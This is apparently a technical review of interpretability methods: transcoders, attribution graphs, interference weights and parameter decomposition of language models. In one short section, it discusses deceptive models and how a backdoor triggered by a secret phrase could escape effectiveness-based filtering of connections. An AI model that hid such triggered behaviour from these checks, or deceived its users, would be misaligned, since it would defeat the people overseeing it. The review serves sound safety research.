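An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model could reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to changes. Many successful interventions are weaker evidence of this than they seem. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, suppressing A is nearly certain to reduce B, because the edge is the product of A's writing vector and B's reading vector. Effects further downstream are more informative, such as whether the change in B then affects C.

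On "36+59=", for example, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if both final digits were 9. But suppressing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if both were 6.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, again with attention frozen. One layer later, the resulting shifts in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The shifts differed even more in size than in direction, perhaps because normalisation was frozen. Larger transcoders gave better reconstructions, but their mechanisms were, if anything,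 slightly less faithful to the original model.

Another objection is that a graph of influences cannot be run as a program. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues make this point about the attribution graphs in their own work, though they still consider them a useful picture of how information flows. A transcoder graph is better in one respect. Before pruning, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, so one could recompute the activations on the prompt the graph was built for. But a different prompt would have different attention patterns, normalisation and errors, and the graph has no rule for computing them.

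### The same output by another route

In some cases we can be sure that a transcoder has the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a small network that computes absolute values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder normally recovers these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises *p* and outputs *p*:

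y = p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The network has no unit for *p*, but the extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. Its output differs from the network's when the input changes slightly. For example, if λ = 1, b = 2 and the first entry of *p* is raised to 1.1, the true output starts with 1.1, 1, 1, while this feature gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1.

*DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in an image generator and concluded that its transcoders were faithful enough for circuit tracing because the replacement model produced images similar to the original model's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to this kind of inference. Matching outputs tests behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike on the test inputs.

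One reply is that a transcoder has to match the model's intermediate state after every layer as well as its final output, and Olah accepts that this limits how far the transcoder and the model can diverge. He also tested a remedy that penalises differences between the transcoder's Jacobian (the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input) and the network's. This removed the false feature in the toy problem but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

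The reply is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can skip steps. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computed

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer worked out the two XORs, and the second combined them. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed every output perfectly, but with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

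The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. If one feature writes equally strongly to four layers, its joined writing vector is only twice as long as for one layer, so the penalty at most doubles, whereas four separate features would incur it four times. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They suggest penalising each layer's writing vector separately, but a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

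The choice of transcoder can change the explanation. Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The explanation from per-layer transcoders combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with some memorisation, while the one from a cross-layer transcoder was almost entirely memorisation. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence, which makes the per-layer explanation more plausible. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and Lange and colleagues allow that the cross-layer explanation could be right here. A network with only 16 possible inputs is also unusually easy to replace with a lookup table.

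### Getting back to the MLP weights

Attribution graphs replace all of the model's own MLP weights with the reading and writing vectors of the imitation. They keep the embedding and unembedding matrices and the value and output matrices of the attention heads, and Kamath and colleagues add the queries and keys. In a standard transformer layer, the MLP block holds about two thirds of the weights. The graph for "DAG" can therefore be right about every step without showing which neurons to change.

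To get back to the weights, one would need to find the neurons that do a feature's work. Comparing Jacobians is a natural way to start, since both are sums with one term per unit:

J of the MLP = Σ g′(x · rⱼ) · wⱼ rⱼᵀ (over neurons)

J of the transcoder = Σ dᵢ eᵢᵀ (over active features)

If a feature stands for a certain group of neurons, the neurons' terms in the first sum should add up to roughly the feature's term in the second. One would then ablate those neurons' weights and check on many inputs that the feature's contribution disappears and little else changes. For a cross-layer feature, one would have to do this at every layer it writes to.

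Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made the first of these comparisons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they found many "neuron features", whose reading and writing vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. These typically made up around half of all feature activity in late layers, but much less in early ones. Such features are easy to trace back to weights, because the matching neuron's weights are the obvious candidates. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

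The other features are harder to connect to the weights. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was the same with the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 with the other features alone. The other features also varied more between training runs, and in one type of transcoder many of them had stayed close to their random starting values. In preliminary tests on two cross-layer transcoders, features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to match neurons less well.

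A low similarity doesn't prove that the remaining features are false. Olah expects that under superposition, where a feature may be spread over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, the MLP's Jacobian will contain traces of those purposes that a good transcoder should leave out. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found cases where a transcoder seems to help. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings are active, and the transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time into cleaner features for the colour. Tracing these features back would lead to a small group of neurons.

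In another experiment, they started training with the reading vectors set to the directions of neurons, plus a little noise. The share of features whose reading vectors resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Much of this resemblance may be left over from the starting values, so it doesn't show that neurons are the right units. But the result means that reconstruction error can't determine whether a feature corresponds to particular weights.

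## Why connections between features are hard to read from the weights

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. A general account of a model would have to hold for every input. The obvious place to look for one is the virtual weights between features, which stay the same across prompts if we ignore normalisation. Imperfect features make these weights hard to read. But even with a perfect set of features, each standing for exactly one thing the model represents, many of the connections between them would still be misleading.

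### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass three features through a channel with only two dimensions and report the value of each at the other end. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, Elhage and colleagues find that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart. The network writes each feature along its direction and reads it along the same direction. The virtual weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between them:

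| | from feature 1 | from feature 2 | from feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| to output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| to output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The task needs only the three connections on the diagonal. Someone who took the other six at face value would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two, although the task doesn't require inhibition.

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three outputs receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the interference has no effect on the result. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, each of their outputs receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should be. If all three are active with strength 1, the directions cancel and every output is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are seldom active together.

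These features are correct by construction, so better ones wouldn't help. The six unwanted connections are also unavoidable in this network. Removing them would require a table of virtual weights with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank three, but everything passes through two dimensions, so the table can have rank two at most.

Olah called this problem "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). If two layers both hold more features than they have dimensions, the connections between them have to overlap too. A connection from feature *i* to feature *j* also shows up between features *k* and *l*, in proportion to

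overlap = (direction of i · direction of k) × (direction of j · direction of l)

If the two products are 0.3 and 0.2, a connection of strength 5 adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.3 to the other connection. A single leak is small, but a virtual weight includes one from every connection whose features overlap with its own. Leaks can also help the model. If two layers both use the triangle, the connection from feature 1 to itself adds (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 to the connection from feature 2 to itself, which the task needs.

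### What counts as interference

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, offer two definitions. The first compares each virtual weight with the ideal weight that the connection would have if the layers had room for every feature:

interference = virtual weight − ideal weight

The second method removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in loss. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if it falls or stays the same.

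Under both definitions, the six weights of −0.5 are interference. Removing the weight from feature 1 to output 2 changes nothing when only one feature is active, and corrects output 2 when features 1 and 2 are active together. The definitions differ for a useful connection whose weight should be 1 but is 0.7. Under the first definition, the difference of −0.3 is interference, while under the second, the whole weight of 0.7 is real.

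Neither definition is practical for a large model. A transcoder with ten million features has about 10¹⁴ feature pairs. The first definition would require optimising a matrix with that many entries, and the second would require a separate ablation for each pair.

Olah and colleagues first studied a network that passes 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained it twice with different random seeds and compared the virtual weights. The real connections were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference in one run was unrelated to that in the other. With longer training, the interference became more structured, but only the real connections agreed perfectly between the runs.

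In that network the real weights were also larger, so one could have found them by size. This isn't true of real language models, where earlier work had found a feature for base64 text whose real and apparently spurious connections overlapped in size. To reproduce the overlap, the researchers built a second network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, and trained it to imitate a known, sparse set of connections between the features. They then tried four cheap ways of picking out the real ones:

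- **Size.** Large virtual weights are more likely to be real.
- **Frequency.** So are connections between features that are often active together.
- **Expected attribution.** This is the virtual weight times the average activation of the source, counting the source as zero whenever the target is inactive.
- **Target-weighted attribution.** This is the virtual weight times the average of (source activation × target activation), divided by the average target activation.

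For example, a virtual weight of 3 between two features that are never active together has an expected attribution of zero. A virtual weight of 0.2 has an expected attribution of 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.04 if the two features are active together on a tenth of all tokens and the source feature has an activation of 2 on those tokens.

Olah and colleagues argue that finding every real connection matters less than finding the ones with the largest effects on the loss, and by that standard the scores that take little compute looked much more promising. But all except the first depend on the texts used to measure the activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that target-weighted attributions can differ greatly from the weights they started from, so they no longer reflect the weights alone. They also miss inhibition, because if one feature reliably keeps another from activating, the two are never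 active together and the inhibitory connection between them scores zero.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the second experiment, but reproducing the original behaviour required freezing one of the network's two matrices. It trained a score for every virtual weight so that keeping only the top-scoring weights, however many were kept, gave the lowest possible loss. These scores did far better than the ones that take little compute. Removing the lowest-scoring weights also brought the loss below that of the intact network, which is good evidence that the interference was harmful. Removing all six weights of −0.5 from the triangle would also lower the loss, leaving a perfect network.

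### A language model with 331 million connections

Interference is easy to find in a toy network because the researchers know which connections should be there. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for it in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, a residual stream with 256 dimensions, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation steps, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the connections between input tokens, positions, features and output logits:

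| Connections | Number |
|---|---|
| Token or position → logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position → feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature → logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position → attention head → logit | 83.9 million |
| Token or position → attention head → feature | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where a head attends | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million connections in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's errors added back, these connections reproduce the model's output exactly.

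Turner and colleagues scored each connection in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence that removing it would cause, using the Fisher information as before. For a connection of weight *w* to a logit, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p (1 − p)

where *s* is the activation of the source (1 if a token is present and 0 if it isn't) and *p* is the probability of the target token. Its *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when one removes it, which is the second definition again. A negative value means that the connection is harmful. Effectiveness is cheap enough to compute for all 331 million connections. Helpfulness takes much more data, because a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so for most kinds of connection they measured it only on samples.

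The formula shows why a large weight can matter less than a small one. Consider two invented connections from the same token. The first has weight 2 and points to a word that the model gives a probability of one in a million and that never comes next. Without the connection, the probability would be about one in seven million, so the effectiveness is only 0.000002. The second has weight 0.5 and points to a word that the model gives a probability of 30% and that comes next 30% of the time. Without the connection, the model would give it only 21%. The effectiveness is 0.026, about 13,000 times higher than that of the first connection.

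### Why "IN" points to "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which occurs in its training text in capitalised titles of academic papers. To do so, it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". It predicts "E" because this is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three paths to the output, although none of them ranks it first. The direct path from the current token and its position ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first.

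The largest direct connection from "IN" to any logit is to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because the other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that it never becomes plausible. When connections from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness instead of size, the top ones all lead to capitalised, pronounceable tokens, with "T" first and "E" second.

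This is the clearest case of interference in a trained language model so far. It doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens rather than features that had to be discovered. The only remaining explanation is that the connection passes through just 256 dimensions, which more than 4,000 tokens share. The model was small and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have a different amount of interference.

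The largest connections sometimes make sense. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, they promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest connections to Arabic script. Ranking connections by effectiveness instead of size moves these down, though some harmful connections stay near the top among the helpful ones.

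Large weights can also mislead by cancelling out. Another feature activates on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from token positions. Turner and colleagues found that position reaches the feature along two paths, one direct and one through attention, and that the two contributions almost cancel. The most useful direct connections are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace, which raise the amount of input the feature needs from attention before it activates. Line breaks have a weak positive connection, so in code they activate the feature and spaces don't. A list of the feature's strongest positive inputs would leave out these whitespace and line-break connections.

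### Removing the connections that do nothing

If most of the 331 million connections are interference, one could delete them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues removed connections in order of effectiveness, lowest first, and measured the loss in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, versus 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

| Share of connections removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
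|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. But even after removing 85%, about 50 million connections remain. Removing 99% leaves about as many connections as the original model has parameters, but it badly damages the predictions.

A better score would probably make little difference. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and at least tens of percent were helpful by more than the margin of error. That amounts to tens of millions of helpful connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Most of them help very little, and 2.43% of all connections account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, while 13.6% account for 99%. Those shares still correspond to about 8 million and 45 million connections. These figures treat connections one at a time, so removing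 many together could have a larger or smaller effect than they suggest.

As with single weights, a small average rise in loss can hide a large effect on a few rare tokens. The model could therefore have lost many obscure facts even if its average loss rises by only 0.01 nats.

There can be more helpful connections than parameters because each parameter contributes to many connections. For example, one entry of this model's unembedding matrix affects all of the nearly 30,000 connections to one output token. One can delete the connection from "IN" to "utions" from a list of virtual weights, but no edit to the original weights removes only that connection. The list describes how the model behaves, but finding the particular parameters behind a connection is a separate problem.

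### Can safety research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think that interference can probably be ignored, at least when the aim is to check what a model has learned to do. Interference raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, so training produces it only because the model has limited space. If a model has learned to deceive its users, the connections responsible should therefore be real ones, not interference. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced of this, and they suggest that reading a model's general rules may depend on it. If interference does matter for safety, there may be far too many connections to check.

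One reason for doubt is that interference may help make adversarial examples work. These are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to a person, that cause a network to make a mistake. In the triangle, an attacker could halve output 1 by activating feature 2. With many features, the attacker can change each one by less. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the target. Ordinary inputs almost never raise so many overlapping features together, so the network works well on them without protection against this kind of attack.

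In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced their superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations. Reconstruction was better for the more robust versions, as they expected, but something other than superposition could have caused this.

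In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small networks to calculate the most damaging change to an input. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the attacks that a standard search found. The predicted structure also appeared in image classifiers, mostly ones with an artificially narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it. They also found that networks trained on similar data can develop similar overlaps, which is why an attack on one often works on another. This makes comparing random seeds a weaker test for interference, because two models trained on real text, where features are correlated, may share some of it.

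None of these experiments involved language models. Still, the argument for ignoring interference seems much stronger for ordinary inputs than for inputs designed to cause harm. An attacker can activate combinations of features that never occurred in the training data, and connections that looked useless on that data may then have large effects.

The scores also depend on the text used to compute them. Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. On text without the phrase, the connections that produce this behaviour would have no effect, so a filter based on effectiveness would delete them along with the interference. Filtering this way therefore loses some of the advantage that reading weights has over behavioural tests.

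### Would better features solve the problem?

Turner and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to their choice of units. A model's connections can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. If thousands of tokens that end words all promote thousands of tokens that begin new ones, a list of token-to-token connections has millions of entries, but a list of connections between groups has only one. They also note that some of their transcoder's features still have several meanings, and that the four attention heads probably do too.

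Better units could therefore leave far fewer helpful connections. They would not remove interference, because it occurs even in the triangle, where the features are perfect. As long as a model represents more things than it has dimensions, some connections between them will be wrong. The hope is that with the right units, nearly all connections would be useless or harmful, and the helpful ones would be few enough to read. Nobody has yet found such units, even for a model with one layer.

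Another option is to split the weights into parts instead of starting from activations. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference with this approach, because the parts also communicate through the residual stream. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has tested whether such methods can separate real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

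## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, then identifies which of these the model needs for a given input. Because the pieces are themselves weights, nobody has to translate features back into weights.

### One matrix, many possible sums

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, like the update that ROME adds to an MLP block. It has a reading vector *v* and a writing vector *u*. Given an input *x*, it computes the number x · v and adds that multiple of *u* to the output. The usual name for such a piece is a parameter subcomponent, or "part" for short. The whole matrix is

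W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ

A typical part contributes a little to almost every entry in W, so the parts are not subsets of the weights. An entry of 0.7, for example, might be the sum of 0.5 from one part, 0.3 from another and −0.1 from a third.

There are infinitely many such sums for any matrix. Take the three features that share two dimensions in a triangle. The matrix that writes them into those dimensions has one column per feature:

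| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

A weight matrix with two rows and three columns, one column for each feature, can be split by columns into three rank-one parts or by rows into two. Either set of parts adds up to the same matrix. But when only feature 2 is active, the column split needs only one part, because the other two receive zero as input, while the row split needs both of its parts. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, cannot give each feature its own part, because the matrix has rank two and so the decomposition has only two parts.

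*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed three requirements for choosing among the possible sums. The parts should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For the triangle, these requirements favour the columns.

### From gradients to random removal

In January 2025 they introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component was a set of weights for the whole network, so it could span several layers. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate the importance of every component, kept the *k* highest-scoring components, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. It also penalised high-rank components.

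In a toy network with 40 features in 10 dimensions, APD found a component for every column of the matrix. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine of 0.996, but were about 6% too small. A harder test used 50 neurons that together compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), so many neurons have to serve several functions. APD again found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function.

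APD was impractical for larger models. Every component took as much memory as the entire network, and the user had to choose *k* in advance. APD also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing something. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems. Its method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one parts and tests each part's importance by removing some or all of it.

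For every part and every input, small networks learn to predict a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0, the output should stay the same however much of the part one removes. If *g* is 1, the part has to stay intact. During training, SPD multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

A part with an importance of 0.2 therefore keeps between 20% and 100% of its strength. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importances, so a part should end up with a high importance only if the output would change without it. The number of parts needed can vary between inputs, and nobody has to choose *k*.

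SPD recovered the columns of the toy matrices with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and sizes within about 3%. On the network with 100 functions, APD had split the MLP's writing matrix into about 100 components, one per function, whereas SPD found 50 parts that inputs tend to need all together. The SPD researchers think APD's split was wrong because *k* was badly chosen. They had been unsure beforehand which result to expect, so the correct decomposition was not fully known even for a toy network built to test these methods.

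Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), also from 2025, still relies on gradients. It looks for low-rank directions in the space of all weights, a few of which are enough to rebuild the gradient for any one input. L3D recovered the known subnetworks of several toy models almost perfectly, and was also applied to a transformer and an image network. Like other gradient methods, it shows which weights an output is sensitive to, but not necessarily what would happen without them.

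### The five losses of VPD

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended SPD to all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model. The new version, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), minimises a weighted sum of five losses during training.

One loss ties the parts to the original weights. The parts may not add up to W exactly, so VPD defines a remainder, Δ = W − Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ, and penalises its size:

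remainder loss = average of the squared entries of Δ

The remainder always has a causal importance of zero, so the model is supposed to work without it.

Two further losses compare outputs. VPD multiplies each part by its *m*, runs the model with the altered matrices, and measures the KL divergence from the original predictions:

random-removal loss = KL with every r chosen at random

adversarial-removal loss = KL with the r values chosen to make it as large as possible

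An optimiser searches for the most damaging values by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the KL divergence. The random version mainly stops training from stalling early on, but also keeps the model accurate under typical removals.

The importance loss keeps the number of needed parts small:

importance loss = average over token positions of Σ gᵢᵖ

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A part with an importance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum when *p* = 2 and 0.76 when *p* = 0.4, while a fully important part always adds 1. By the end of training, the sum is therefore close to a count of the needed parts.

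The remaining loss discourages parts that do two unrelated jobs. A rank-one matrix can be the sum of two others, for instance if both write in the same direction but read from different ones. The importance loss gives no reason to separate them, since any input that needs the combined part would need at least one of the two. VPD therefore adds

frequency loss = average over token positions of Σ gᵢᵖ · log₂(1 + nᵢ)

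where nᵢ is the sum of gᵢᵖ over the whole batch, roughly the number of positions that need part *i*. In a batch of 1,000 positions, a part needed at 500 of them contributes 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480, before averaging. Two parts needed at 250 positions each contribute about 3,990 together, so splitting the part lowers the loss. The researchers added this loss partly because they had noticed parts that seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when x · v was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

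In VPD, a single transformer predicts all the importances from the language model's activations. Going by its published dimensions, this transformer has more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it analyses. VPD can list the parts that an input needs, but explaining why it selects those parts would require interpreting the larger network, which nobody has done.

### Why every combination has to work

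VPD's central requirement is that removing the unneeded parts, in any combination and to any degree, doesn't change the output. Several kinds of bad decomposition would pass the much easier test of removing them all at once.

One of them labels both parts of a cancelling pair as unneeded, such as a part that adds 5 to a logit and another that subtracts 5. If these parts keep fractions r₁ and r₂ of their strength, the logit shifts by

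5r₁ − 5r₂

Random values give an average shift of about 1.7 in either direction, and the worst choice gives a shift of 5, so VPD has to count these parts as important.

Partially removing a part can reveal that an output depends on it, even when removing it completely happens to leave the output unchanged. For example, if the output is |2*m* − 1|, where *m* is the part's strength, it is 1 with the part intact (*m* = 1) or gone (*m* = 0), but 0 at half strength.

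The most extreme case is a lookup table. For every input in the training data, one could invent a part that produces the right output on its own and mark it as needed only for that input. One more part, marked as never needed, would make up the difference between the sum of the other parts and the real weights. This decomposition would add up exactly to the real weights and reproduce every output using one part per input, but it would explain nothing, because one could construct it without looking inside the model.

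We can see how the stricter test exposes this in a network with a single weight, y = 2x, and three possible inputs. The table assigns each input its own part of size 2, and the leftover part is 2 − 6 = −4. On the first input, its own part alone gives the right answer. But if we also leave the second input's part switched on, the weight becomes 4 and the answer is twice what it should be. A decomposition with one part of size 2, needed on every input, always gives the right answer.

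The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one text and another set for the output on a second, the two sets together should still give approximately the right output on both. In principle, researchers could build an account of the whole model this way, which isn't possible with a graph that holds for only one prompt.

Random removals are not enough to enforce the requirement. Suppose there are 100 supposedly unneeded parts, half of which raise a logit by 0.1 each while the other half lower it by 0.1 each. At random strengths, their effects mostly cancel, and the logit typically shifts by about 0.3. An optimiser that keeps the 50 positive parts and removes the 50 negative ones shifts it by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found such damaging combinations in decompositions trained with random removals only.

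But this example also shows that the requirement can be too strict. If each of those small effects is only interference from a mechanism the model isn't using, it would be odd to call all 100 parts important. So when the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same values of *r* for every text in a batch. Interference varies from text to text, so values chosen to exploit it on one text should do little harm on the others.

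### A language model in 10,000 parts

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices and left the embedding matrix whole. It could use up to 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 ended up with a meaningful role. On average, 205 of these were important at each token position. Each part has at most 3,840 numbers, so 205 parts amount to less than 3% of the 28 million.

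| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training at which the original model had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that these differences in loss are larger than they look. With only the needed parts, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The 205 parts therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned later.

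The number of parts seems to reflect something about the model. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders trained on the same model kept using nearly all the features they were given, as expected from feature splitting. VPD's parts were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, on a test where a language model had to spot the one text that didn't belong with the others. This held only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1.

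### Attention shared between heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any others, whereas transcoders replace only the MLP blocks. It splits the combined matrices of all the heads in a layer, so a part can belong to several heads at once. If query part *a* has reading vector vₐ and writes uₐ into a head's queries, and key part *b* does the same for its keys, their contribution to the attention from position *i* to position *j* is

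(x(i) · vₐ) × (uₐ · u_b) × (x(j) · v_b)

with an adjustment for the distance between the positions. The full attention score is the sum over all pairs of parts. It resembles the sum over pairs of features in Kamath and colleagues' method, except that the terms here are pieces of the query and key matrices.

In layer 1 (counting from 0), one query part and one key part are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. In several heads, their product is large at short distances and small or negative at longer ones, which suggests that together they make the heads look at recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. This ablation is the stronger evidence. Parts can span all heads by default, so the fact that their weights do so is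 weak evidence that the heads work together.

A more specialised query part in the same layer has a large x · v on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". But it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is a problem". On "she is", x · v is also large, but there is no matching key, so the part has little effect on which tokens the heads attend to. This difference shows up in causal importance but not in the size of x · v alone.

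### Closing a bracket

To trace a single prediction, the researchers relearn the importances for one prompt, requiring only that the chosen token's probability be preserved when parts are removed at random or adversarially. They then draw an edge between each pair of remaining parts. The edge's strength is the source's activation times the source's importance times the rate at which the source directly changes the target.

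Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">". The graph for this prediction has 158 parts, most of which seem to deal with closing brackets and similar symbols. The two with the largest positive influence on the output belong to the MLP writing matrices of layers 2 and 3. The researchers removed these and other parts from the original model:

| Removed from the original model | Probability of ">" |
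|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Either of the two MLP parts alone | 0.158 or 0.243 |
| Both MLP parts | 0.046 |
| The graph's attention output parts in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| The graph's attention output parts in layer 2 | 0.02 |
| The graph's attention output parts in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |

The changes in the model's other predictions show what the parts contribute. Without the two MLP parts, the model predicts other closing symbols such as ")", so it still seems to detect that something needs closing. Removing the layer 2 attention parts has a similar effect, raising the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. Without the layer 1 attention parts, the model's top prediction is that the text ends. The exception in layer 3 is a part that influences a great many others. Removing it ruins the prediction, probably because it sets the typical size of activations.

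Layer 2 also builds on layer 1, which moves information about the open bracket to the position of "v", partly through the general attention to recent tokens. That information helps trigger a layer 2 query that specifically matches opening symbols.

A much simpler account of the same prediction is misleading. If the researchers keep only the parts with high importance and never test other combinations, they get a graph with 14 parts that predicts ">" correctly but fails completely when an optimiser chooses which of the other parts to switch back on.

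The contrast was similar for "The princess lost", where the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts on their own raised this to 0.895. Some of them carry information from "princess" to the next position, and the others detect a verb that a pronoun could follow. Under adversarial removal, the probability fell below 0.0005, whereas the 150-part graph that took such removals into account kept it at 0.443. The small graph includes the most influential parts but omits whatever keeps other words from becoming more likely than "her".

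Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues suspect that this problem affects much of the research on finding small sufficient circuits. It may apply to Kervadec and colleagues' finding that 0.1% of a model's edges are enough to recover its top prediction. Kervadec and colleagues set all the other edges to zero together, so their test could not have detected edges that normally oppose one another.

### Comparison with transcoders

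The researchers also replaced all four MLP blocks at once, either with transcoders or with the parts that VPD marks as needed. With standard training, VPD increased the loss less than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same number of active units. This was true whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP block or the total number of weights in use.

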